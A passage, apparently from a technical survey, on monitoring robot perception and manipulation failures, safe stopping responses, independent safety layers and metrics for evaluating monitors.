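| Rendered image and silhouette, trained classifier | 0.778 | 0.860 |
| Confidence of every point, trained classifier | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Confidences, distances and back-projection | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| All signals, including rendering | 0.827 | 0.910 |

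Most of the improvement came from training the classifier, although Chan credits geometry. Giving the classifier all the confidences, instead of using only the lowest, raised the AUROC by 13.5 points at the 5° limit, and adding the geometric signals raised it by another 3.2. The pose estimator was poor, with errors above 5° in about half of its estimates and above 10° in a fifth. As with person detectors, a better estimator would give the classifier fewer failures to learn from. Chan did not test errors in position, which can spoil a grasp just as easily.

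### A second look at the part

Symmetry is a problem for all of these checks. A drive shaft with one small flat on its side has nearly the same silhouette however far it has turned, so the checks can miss a wrong rotation. Hagelskjær's system therefore calculates a probability for each possible rotation and uses a part only if the uncertainty is below a limit. If the uncertainty is too high, the robot takes a second image from another angle and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the first image gives a 60% probability for one orientation and 40% for its mirror image, and the second gives 90% and 10%. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, which rescale to 93% and 7%. This calculation is valid only if the errors in the two images are independent, which may not be true when there is glare on shiny metal.

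A correct pose can be out of date by the time the gripper closes, because its fingers may push the part. In Hagelskjær's cell, a UR5 arm holds each part in front of a white backlight, and a camera compares its outline with the one expected from the planned grasp. If the outlines differ, the robot rejects the grasp. One camera cannot see every side of the part, so the system assumes that a matching outline means a correct grasp.

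Hagelskjær ran each version of the system until it had inserted 40 parts. Without the check, 89% of insertions succeeded, which implies about five failures. With the check, no insertions failed, but the robot needed 2.8 grasps per insertion instead of 2.5. Laying every part on a flat tray and grasping it again also led to no failures, with 2.25 grasps per insertion. The best version combined the check, the tray and the second view, and needed 1.91 grasps because parts that passed the check could skip the tray. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

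Tarsi and colleagues ran enough picks to measure how monitoring affects output. Their UR5e arm carries a consumer depth camera on its wrist and photographs the bin from a new position in each cycle. The system attempts a grasp only if it has found the part at least twice, including in the latest image, and the poses agree to within 10° and 7.5 mm. In 30-minute runs with cylindrical metal parts, this check raised the share of successful grasps from 84.2% to 96.3%. The system found no acceptable grasp in 2.4% of cycles, up from none, but it still picked more parts, 598 an hour instead of 554. These figures imply that failed grasps fell from about 104 to 23 an hour.

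Some of the gain must come from averaging the poses, which makes them more accurate, rather than rejecting bad ones. Tarsi and colleagues also counted a grasp as successful if the part reached the target bin in any orientation, so we can infer little from the result about assembly, where orientation matters.

A monitor can also trigger different responses depending on the level of uncertainty. In *MaskVal* (2024), a robot picks parts from a conveyor. It grasps a part if the uncertainty of the pose is low, moves to a better viewpoint and takes another image if the uncertainty is moderate, and otherwise keeps searching.

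### Force, touch and sound

After the gripper closes, the robot can check its grasp without a camera. If the fingers close completely when the part should have stopped them 20 mm apart, they have missed it. Tarsi and colleagues monitor the position and speed of the fingers throughout the movement, since fingers that suddenly move closer together suggest that the part is slipping.

Assembly is harder to judge because a force peak alone does not prove a failure. *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug meets strong resistance both when it seats correctly and when it hits the panel beside the socket. Its detector is a small network that takes in recent fingertip forces and arm and gripper movements. It confirms a failure only if its score stays above a limit for a sustained period, so brief pauses and bumps don't trigger it.

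Which sensor works best depends on the task. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) compared how well different signals showed that parts had clicked together in about 500 snap-fit insertions with a Franka arm. Joint effort gave an F1 score of 0.86, and force along the direction of insertion gave 0.87. Pressure pads inside the fingers reached only 0.69 and missed 37% of the clicks, so a robot that relied on them would often treat a successful insertion as a failure.

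Accepting a faulty part is a worse error than rejecting a good one, because the faulty part then moves on down the line. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) describes a robot that screws caps onto vials and checks its own work. The touch-based check was right 98% of the time in tests on recorded data, but only 76% of the time in use. The study attributes the drop to the check accepting caps that were not properly fastened. The accuracy of a check based on force and torque fell only from 99% to 94%.

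In *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) combined images and sound in a failure detector called FINO-Net. They recorded a Baxter humanoid robot 324 times as it pushed, placed, poured or stacked objects or put them into containers. The robot failed in 173 of the recordings, by colliding with something, missing the object, spilling, overfilling or knocking the object over. A depth camera on its head captured colour and depth images, and a microphone on its torso recorded the sound. FINO-Net takes eight pairs of images, four from before the action and four from after it, along with the full sound recording.

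With all three inputs, FINO-Net reached a recall (the share of cases found) of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.87. Recall was 0.76 without the sound and 0.65 with the sound alone, so the sound and the other inputs complement each other. All the recalls are multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the test set had only 37 recordings and that adding the sound corrected four of them. FINO-Net needs images of the arm withdrawing, so it cannot stop a part from falling, but it can stop the robot from stacking the next part on one that has already toppled.

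### From image to motion in one network

All the pose checks need an estimated pose, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not produce. A VLA takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. If it locates a part incorrectly, the only visible result is a movement towards the wrong place, and a monitor cannot detect the error without the part's actual location.

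Companies and laboratories are developing many such models, but few are close to meeting a factory's needs. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 broadly trained models for handling objects, including VLAs. Their 149 criteria covered areas such as safety, response time, robust perception and the cost of integration. A language model made the 48,276 individual judgements, and the team compared its judgements with those of experts. They found industrial maturity "limited and uneven", and even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. Models tended to do well in only one or two areas. The survey dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

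A monitor for a VLA can instead score the whole run by repeatedly estimating whether the robot is still likely to finish its task. The approach is older than most VLAs. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, trained a network to predict how a scene would develop if the robot carried on. Their monitor predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and alerts a person to watch if too many look unfamiliar or end in failure. It learned to recognize failure from the moments just before people had taken over, so the team did not have to let the robot fail on purpose. On a real gear-assembly task, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 82.9% of runs in the third round of training, against 70% with an earlier method that used a similar number of interventions.

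### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, start from the idea that a VLA's internal values contain an estimate of how far the task has come. They recorded these values during successful runs of π0.5, a widely studied VLA, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the share of the run still to come. The monitor's score is:

lag = predicted share remaining − (1 − t ÷ μ)

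where t is the time since the start and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 30 s on average, half the task should remain after 15 s. If the formula predicts that 70% remains, the lag is 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a limit, and it ignores runs that are ahead of schedule.

The calculation takes 0.026 ms, because the VLA has already computed the values it uses. A separate vision-language model that estimates progress from video took 550 ms in the same test. But the alarm goes off only after the lag has built up. If the arm freezes while it is on schedule, the lag in the 30 s example grows by 1/30 every second and takes 6 s to reach 0.2.

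The team tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, half of them failures. Over whole runs, the AUROC was 0.909. With the limit set so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, the monitor detected none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. On average, it detected these failures 60% of the way through the run. A competing monitor trained on failures as well as successes detected 37% by halfway and 72% by the end.

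A factory robot should fail much less often than half the time. If it failed in 20 of 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 13 of the failures and raise 49 false alarms.

The tests on a real Franka arm are less conclusive. The arm performed six tasks, 20 times each, such as stacking blocks, putting a knife into a bowl and pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for judging individual moments, the highest of any monitor they tried. But their scores for the six tasks average 0.72, below the 0.76 average for a monitor that measures how unusual the VLA's internal values are. On the coffee beans, the AUROC was 0.26, far worse than guessing. The team suggests that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the internal values hardly change. The result is also unstable, because a version that had never trained on the coffee task scored 0.84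 on it.

### Finding the moment of failure

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train their monitor on failures too. It reads the values from which the VLA produces each movement and gives every moment a failure score between 0 and 1. Nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The training data contain only the outcome of each run, and two rules do the rest:

- The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
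- In a failed run, the average score after the sharpest jump must exceed the average before it by a set margin.

With these rules, the monitor does not have to treat a whole failed run as bad when the robot may have worked perfectly until it dropped the part. Conformal prediction then uses the scores of successful runs to set an alarm limit for each moment. The team set target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs and averaged the results. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm.

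| Test | VLA | Runs that succeeded | Balanced accuracy, known tasks | Balanced accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulation | OpenVLA | 51.0% | 0.852 | 0.834 |
| LIBERO simulation | π0 | 84.2% | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| VLABench simulation | π0.5 | 40.3% | 0.856 | 0.713 |
| xArm 6, cubes | π0.5 | 61.2% | 0.966 | 0.914 |
| xArm 6, kitchen objects | π0.5 | 63.7% | 0.968 | 0.972 |

The results on the real arm are the best, and a balanced accuracy of 0.966 means that fewer than 7% of successful runs caused an alarm. However, these results come from 320 runs in total, with about 40 for each figure. The target false-alarm rates would also be too high for most production lines, since a robot that completes 120 tasks an hour could raise 18 to 30 false alarms an hour and still meet them. For new tasks the targets are only approximate, because the team set the limits using tasks the monitor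 already knew, and conformal prediction assumes that old and new runs are alike.

In the LIBERO tests, the monitor raised alarms on average 2% to 8% of the run's length before the failure began, or 0.6 to 2.4 s in a 30 s run. The multimodal model GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure from video, and human raters who checked a sample agreed with about 91% of its choices. The averages include only failures that the monitor caught. Some of the early alarms may also be luck, since a false alarm counts as an early success if the run later fails for another reason.

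Bhardwaj's monitor seems slower, but it had to keep false alarms to 5% and was trained without examples of failures. A fair comparison would use the same runs and the same false-alarm rate.

### A successful task can still be dangerous

Both studies define failure as not completing the task, and neither tested whether its monitor reacts to a person. A worker could lean into the path of an arm that is placing a carrot in a bowl while the task stays on schedule and the movements look like those of other successful runs. In that case, neither monitor would be expected to raise an alarm. A run can also fail without endangering anyone, for example when the arm stops short of a block.

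A failed task can itself create a hazard, for example when the gripper drops a heavy casting or swings a badly held blade. Published detection rates count all failures equally, so a monitor that catches nine in ten stalled runs but misses every dropped load could still have a high rate. A plant would have to count dangerous failures separately, and none of these test sets contains enough of them for that. A robot working near people still needs separation monitoring that doesn't depend on the VLA, however well the VLA's monitor predicts task failures.

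## What should the robot do when the monitor raises an alarm?

A robot usually reacts to an alarm by stopping. *ARC-2* (2026) describes the three stop categories of the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes the power immediately, category 1 brakes under control before removing it, and category 2 brakes under control and keeps the power on. A robot can also slow down, switch to a simpler sensor or controller, or ask a person for help. Each reaction is safe only under certain conditions.

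| Reaction | Safe only if |
|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | the robot and its load stay put without power |
| Brake and hold still with the power on | the motors and their controller still work, and the arm is not pressing on anybody |
| Slow down | the robot can still stop in time, or contact at the lower speed is harmless |
| Switch to a simpler sensor or controller | the replacement covers the same hazard and does not share the fault |
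| Ask a person | the robot can wait safely, even if nobody answers |

Cutting the power needs no working software, but it may release a load or make a robot fall over, as *Physical AI: A Survey...* (2026) warns. The robot often needs power and a controller that keeps the gripper closed to hold a heavy part. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does not do this automatically. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) measured how far a held object moved after the robot should have stopped. With the original models, it moved 28.7 cm on average. After the models were trained in a holding response, it moved 4.8 cm in one group of tasks and 3.2 cm in another when the stop came mid-task.

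Stopping can do damage even if the robot keeps hold of the part. For example, a soldering iron that stops on a circuit board keeps heating it. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) therefore recommends interrupting the robot at random points in its work and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan.

Slowing down reduces the harm from a collision, because kinetic energy falls with the square of the speed. Kim and colleagues calculated that at 70% speed, the right arm in their soldering cell has at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limits of 0.49 J for a blow to the hand and 1.6 J for the chest. At full speed it would have about 0.60 J, which is too much for the hand. The limit for the face is 0.11 J, so the arm would have to slow to about 43% to meet it. The team considers a blow to the head unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who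 bends down could have their face at that height. The limits also assume a blunt impact, whereas one of the arms carries a hot soldering iron.

A robot that switches to simpler equipment can usually do less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests restricting the workspace or disabling the skills that depend on the failed sensor, with explicit limits for each reduced mode. For example, a mobile robot whose camera network has become unreliable in smoke might keep driving slowly using its laser scanner but stop picking up parts. This would be safe only if the scanner still worked in the smoke.

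The robot can also keep using the network but plan for the worst case. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this in a driving simulator. A second network estimates which true situations could have produced the perception output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation and added only 2.8% to the completion time. The team attributes the 12 failures to estimates that did not always contain the true situation. A robot arm could likewise treat a worker as standing at the nearest plausible point, but this helps little if the network has not reported the worker at all.

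### Asking for help and trying again

Asking a person to take over takes too long to prevent a collision, since someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers a metre in about 0.6 s. It makes more sense once the robot has stopped, or for a task failure that endangers nobody. *ARC-2* requires the operator of such a system to specify who may take over, how long the robot will wait and what it does if nobody qualified responds. If the handover does not happen in time, the robot makes a category 1 or 2 stop. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) adds that after a failed handover the robot must remain in a safe state and alert the operator.

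Requests for help also interrupt other work, so the robot has to choose them well. *Physical AI: A Survey...* describes an experiment in which ten people played a memory card game while supervising simulated robots that were inserting pegs. The robots asked for help when a situation was unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. Both the robots and the people did better at their tasks than with the next-best methods.

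After some failures, the robot can try again without help. For a system that combines a robot with an overhead crane, *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026) lists reversing the last action, trying a different one or leaving the decision to the operator as possible responses. However, moving the arm back does not always undo the damage. In an example from *Physical AI: Concepts...* (2026), a cap slips while a robot is handling a vial. The cap may have moved and its threads may be partly disengaged, so the robot should first keep the vial supported and look again. The robot needs limits on the number of attempts, force and time, and should stop or ask for help when it reaches one.

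Kim and colleagues use this kind of recovery. When a cable sticks at the edge of its hole, a force sensor under the motor registers the load, and the robot pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again. If it runs out of time, it throws the cable away and takes a new one.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts the robot's reactions in a fixed order. The robot first makes a safe stop, then backs up to its last acceptable position, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. Engineers have to verify in advance that the stop works from every state the robot may operate in. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each step, because a robot can avoid collisions by hardly ever moving.

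### From alarms to stops

At 25 frames a second, a camera delivers 90,000 frames an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of them, that makes 4,500 false alarms an hour, or more than one a second. No production line could stop that often, so engineers may require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be:

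0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That would leave about 11 false stops an hour.

The third alarm comes two frames after the first, so waiting for it adds 80 ms to the reaction time. If a person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, the required separation grows by 0.21 m, from 1.09 to 1.30 m in the earlier example. For an arm that reaches 0.7 m in every direction, the circle that people have to stay out of grows from 10.1 to 12.6 m².

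The delay can also be longer than 80 ms, because the monitor may miss a real failure in some frames. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the failure in each frame, independently of the others, it takes 4.8 frames on average to raise three alarms in a row, compared with 1.25 frames for a single alarm. Waiting for three alarms then adds about 140 ms on average.

The robot can avoid the delay by starting to brake at the first alarm and speeding up again if the next frames are normal. An arm that needs 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s would lose about a quarter of its speed in 80 ms. But at 4,500 false alarms an hour, the arm would jerk more than once a second, so this is practical only with a monitor that raises far fewer.

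Waiting does much less harm when the robot is about to restart, because an unnecessary wait only delays production. As in the signal temporal logic example, an alarm can end while the worker is still standing there, so the robot should wait for evidence that the worker has left.

### Why errors last longer than one frame

The figure of 11 false stops an hour is much too low, because successive video frames are nearly identical. A glove that causes a false alarm is usually still on the bench 40 ms later. If 5% of frames still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 4,500 alarms an hour come in about 900 bursts averaging five frames. Since 64% of the bursts last at least three frames, the robot would make 576 false stops an hour. To get back to about 11, it would have to wait for 21 alarms in a row, which takes 0.8 s longer than reacting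 to the first alarm and adds about 2.1 m to the required separation.

Missed detections persist for the same reason. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from road traffic. A laser-based detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before that, the tracking software was 99.9% sure that the car existed. If the detector missed cars independently in 5% of frames, three misses in a row would be so unlikely that the probability would fall to 11%:

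0.05³ × 0.999 ÷ (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

A model in which a car can remain undetectable for several frames gives 87.5%. In a robot cell, software that assumed errors in successive frames were independent could treat a worker as gone after the detector had missed them for only 0.12 s.

The cause of perception errors affects how strongly they depend on each other. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one frame to the next, but not those caused by a reflective car body, because the reflection is present in every frame. Errors caused by welding sparks and by a shiny machine guard might differ in a similar way.

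The length of individual gaps in detection can matter more than their total. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the longest period without a detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did. A car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid it if each gap was short. Robots can bridge short gaps with earlier predictions, as the system with conformal spheres does for up to 0.4 s, but a longer gap has to trigger a stop. Engineers therefore need recordings from the actual cell that show how long errors and alarms last, not just the percentage of frames they affect.

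### A stop that does not depend on AI

Because both the network and its monitor can fail, many engineers prefer not to rely on AI for safety. The AI recognises objects, plans movements and chooses speeds. A separate safety layer, built from certified components such as a laser scanner and a safety controller, can stop the robot whatever the AI commands. The perception monitor can request additional stops but cannot cancel one from the safety layer.

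Michael Bearman argued for this separation in July 2026, in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. MarketScale's *Robot safety is a survival skill not a perk* identifies him as chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. He argues mainly that nobody fully understands how an AI system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. A chatbot that invents an answer may cause only inconvenience, but a comparable error in a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle could injure somebody. A safety layer should therefore follow defined rules that engineers can verify, and work even if the navigation software crashes or misreads the vehicle's surroundings.

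An independent safety layer can still miss hazards. Bearman describes an accident in 2018 at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying, an omission that a risk assessment of the site should have revealed.

Verified rules also depend on correct inputs. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor whose logic a computer has formally proved correct. The monitor tells the robot to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop, depending on the person's distance, the speed, the force and the emergency button. The correct output is to continue when the input shows no human present and everything else is normal, so a missed detection would lead to the wrong instruction without any error in the logic.

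NVIDIA, which sells computing platforms for robots, takes the opposite view to Bearman. It argues that traditional safety no longer works once robots leave their cages and that "AI-driven safety is the key". This is partly true because simple sensors have serious gaps. A laser scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor may miss someone leaning over a table into the arm's path. But a neural network that covers this gap must be reliable enough for a safety function, and adding a monitor alone does not make it that reliable.

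The separate layer also stops the robot needlessly. The simple 20 cm rule did this in Kim and colleagues' replay, adding 23% to production time, compared with 9% for the neural network. The team also tried stop zones that follow each part of the arm and grow with its speed, which added 11%. However, the settings for these zones assume that the arm stops within 10 ms and 5 mm, which would require braking from 1 m/s at a constant rate of about ten times the acceleration of gravity. A stopping time of 0.3 s would add 0.58 m to each zone at the assumed human speed of 2 m/s, so the real increase in production time could be well above 11%.

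A fixed zone takes up floor space too, because it has to allow for the arm moving towards the person at top speed and full stretch. An arm with a reach of 0.7 m can touch only 1.5 m² of floor, but adding a separation distance of 1.09 m expands its zone to 10.1 m². Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues for zones that shrink and grow as the robot and people move.

The safety layer can do some of this without relying on AI, provided it measures the arm's speed itself. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and can then stop in 0.1 s, the required separation falls from 1.09 to 0.56 m, with the same allowances as before, and the safety layer can switch to a smaller zone. The AI can slow the arm early when it detects somebody coming, so that work continues at close range. If the AI misses the person, the arm stays fast and the zone stays large, so the scanner still protects the person by triggering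 a stop, although production time is lost.

### Five hours on a motor line

Kim and colleagues instead relied partly on AI for safety. Their LiDAR-based obstacle network triggers the stop or the reduction to 70% speed, although it has no safety certification. The arms' built-in collision detection provides a further safeguard.

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes of net operating time, or one every 172 s. The average without safety pauses and slowdowns was 159 s, so these interruptions added about 8% to the time per motor, close to the 9% in the replay. The robot slowed or stopped repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded the cell, typically every 12 to 15 minutes, but the team does not report how many times it did so.

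The net operating time excludes three longer pauses that were unrelated to people in the workspace. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. Two of the 324 cable insertions also failed. Each time, the cable snapped into its hole and vibrated, so it briefly appeared fully inserted. The software ended the insertion at that moment, and the cable then settled partway out. Operators found both faults during quality control and repaired each in about 47 s. The team later required the success signal to last for 0.5 s. This is the same remedy as waiting for several alarms in a row, but it is much safer here because the delay only holds up the soldering.

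After the run, the team added checks for eight kinds of production fault. In tests with 60 trials each, the checks detected 78% to 100% of the faults, with failed soldering the hardest to detect. Most checks stop the robot and call an operator. Replacing a wrong cable took 16 s, but repairing the solder feeder took more than five minutes, so the delay after an alarm depends heavily on its cause.

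An experienced worker solders a motor in 141 s, faster than the robot, but using the robot frees the operator to run a neighbouring machine and test finished motors at the same time. Kim and colleagues estimate that this shortens the production stage from 319 s per motor to between 160 and 176 s. Output of the whole line would rise by about 5%.

### Stopping a robot that balances

A safety layer normally relies on being able to cut the power, but a walking humanoid that lost power would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 study by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, therefore treats standing still as a controlled action. If the robot has one foot in the air, it generally has to place that foot before it can stand still. Braking too hard can also make it fall.

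In one cell measuring 3 by 1.5 m, a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up and puts down small cubes. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guards the open side. When somebody crosses it, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command, and the robot's own software brings the robot to a balanced standstill. An operator has to reset the system before work can resume.

The robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, far longer than the system takes to detect the person. The study gives a worst-case total response time of about 1.1 s. This appears to include 39 ms for the wireless link, but the system allows up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the total is 1.27 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in 1.1 s and 2.0 m in 1.27 s, not counting the robot's own movement.

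Ding, Cui and colleagues also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s and never fell. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The team has not yet measured the stopping distance at different speeds or how often the robot stops needlessly.

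A humanoid's stop function is even harder to certify. In a Siemens reference design for conventional machines, two monitored switches cut the power, and the complete stop function has a PFH_D of about 7 in a billion, well within PL e. The humanoid has no equivalent switches and depends on balancing software with an unknown failure rate, running on a computer that is not safety-rated. It also needs power to stay standing. EHS Today points out that a wheeled warehouse robot stays where it is when its battery runs out, whereas a humanoid weighing up to 150 pounds (68 kg) falls.

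*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely from its current state. The network learns from simulated stops and triggers a stop before it is too late to do so safely. This could prevent some falls, but the Siemens team notes that a prediction learned from data does not establish a PFH_D. The method would also make the stop depend on another neural network, which the separate safety layer was meant to avoid.

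## How is the performance of a monitor measured?

Engineers measure a monitor's performance by running it on frames for which they know the correct answer and comparing its alarms with the perception model's errors. Suppose a test has 10,000 frames from a robot cell, and the person detector misses somebody in 200 of them. The monitor raises an alarm on 150 of those 200 frames, and also on 490 frames where the detector was right.

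| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed a person | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Detector was right | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of errors that the monitor catches, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of good frames that raise an alarm, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 150 out of 640, or 23%. Accuracy is the share of all frames that the monitor judges correctly, here 94.6%. It means little when errors are rare, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 98% on the same frames.

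Frame counts also don't show how the misses are spread over time. At 25 frames a second, the 200 bad frames might be eight one-second gaps. A monitor with 75% recall could flag every frame in six gaps and miss the other two entirely. It could also catch all eight, each after a quarter of a second, which a longer separation distance could allow for. A test report should therefore give the number of gaps the monitor caught and the delay before each alarm, as well as the number of frames.

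### Why a high AUROC can mislead

All these figures change with the alarm threshold. The AUROC summarises recall and false positive rate over every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. Other common scores are measured at a single threshold, such as the recall when the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of good frames, or the precision when it catches 80% of errors.

The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, because recall uses only the bad frames and the false positive rate only the good ones. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show how many alarms will be false. For example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, whose scores for good and bad frames follow two bell curves of equal width, raises an alarm on 6.9% of good frames when set to catch 80% of errors. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 frames.

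| Share of frames with an error | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 3,440 | 92% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 6,740 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 6,870 | 1.2% |

All three rows show the same monitor with the same AUROC. It looks excellent when half the test frames are bad, but when only one frame in a thousand is bad, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) when good and bad frames differ greatly in number. An AUPR needs its context too. Random alarms have an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but their AUPR is roughly the error rate, so 0.1 would be poor in the first row and far above chance in the last. A plant that knows its own error rate, e, can calculate the precision to expect from published figures:

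precision = e × recall ÷ (e × recall + (1 − e) × false positive rate)

The result holds only if the recall and false positive rate are the same in the plant as in the published test.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

None of these scores takes account of what the machine does with an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from the consequences instead. They give each perception output two values. The safety return, R_S, adds up the safety of everything that follows from the output until the end of the run, so it is low if a collision follows. The mission return, R_M, adds up the useful work in the same way. The definitions compare the network alone with the network plus monitor and with perfect perception:

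safety gain = average of [R_S(network + monitor) − R_S(network)]

residual hazard = average of [R_S(perfect perception) − R_S(network + monitor)]

availability cost = average of [R_M(network) − R_M(network + monitor)]

The average covers all situations in the operational design domain, weighted by how likely they are. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. This total must be the same for every monitor tested on the same data, so readers can use it to check published tables quickly.

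Running each scenario three times in a simulator gives an estimate of these averages, which can't be calculated for every situation. Miao and colleagues did this for their perception correction in a driving simulator. The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, in 9 with the network alone, and in 42 with the correction. If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe run 0, the safety gain is (42 − 9) ÷ 54 = 0.61 and the residual hazard is (54 − 42) ÷ 54 = 0.22.

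For a set of labelled images, Guerin and colleagues use a much simpler version. The safety return is 0 if the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the output is right and the monitor rejects it, and 1 otherwise. For the 10,000 frames above, this gives:

safety gain = errors with an alarm ÷ all frames = 150 ÷ 10,000 = 0.015

residual hazard = errors without an alarm ÷ all frames = 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005

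availability cost = false alarms ÷ all frames = 490 ÷ 10,000 = 0.049

The first two add up to 0.020, the detector's error rate. Because all three use the same denominator, comparing them shows that this monitor rejects more than three good frames for each error it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm missing a person could cause and how much a stop costs.

Random rejection is a useful baseline. If the monitor had picked its 640 frames at random, it would have caught about 13 of the 200 errors, for a safety gain of 0.0013. The monitor's actual safety gain is almost twelve times as large.

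The simple version leaves out the harm that an alarm itself can cause. Guerin and colleagues show this harm with a drone that has to find an emergency landing place in a city. Their monitor rejects landing zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. When they scored each zone separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the zone the drone finally chose, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, because rejecting a good zone could leave only worse ones. On some images the safety gain was negative. An alarm could also make things worse with a robot if it cut the power to a gripper holding a heavy part.

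### Misses near the robot

The simple version also treats every error as equally dangerous, however far the missed person is from the robot. Engineers can correct this by weighting each miss according to that distance. In the following invented example, two monitors are tested on the same 200 missed people. The highest weight applies within 1.1 m, roughly the separation distance calculated earlier for the arm.

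| Distance from robot | Weight | Missed people | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.1 m | 1 | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| 1.1 to 3 m | 0.2 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Over 3 m | 0 | 100 | 95 | 44 |
| All distances | | 200 | 150 | 120 |

Without weights, monitor A is better, with a safety gain of 0.0150 against B's 0.0120. With weights, A's catches add up to 10 + 9 = 19 and B's to 36 + 8 = 44. Dividing by 10,000 frames gives safety gains of 0.0019 for A and 0.0044 for B, so B is now better. The residual hazard is 0.0033 for A and 0.0008 for B. The availability cost also changes, because stopping for a harmless miss now counts as needless. If each monitor also flags 490 good frames, the availability cost is 0.0585 for A and 0.0534 for B.

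The weights can decide which monitor scores higher, so engineers should base them on the hazard analysis of the cell and fix them before the test. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), a proposal for road vehicles, avoids weights by reporting recall separately for each level of collision risk. In the example, recall within 1.1 m is 25% for monitor A and 90% for monitor B, and these figures are probably more useful to a safety engineer than any weighted total.

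Distance alone can be a misleading measure of danger when people and robots move. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), also about road vehicles, weights each object by its current distance from the vehicle, the closest the two will get and the time until then. If a worker and a robot arm are 2 m apart and approach each other at 2.6 m/s, they meet in under 0.8 s. A worker standing 1 m from an arm that is moving away may be in less danger than that.

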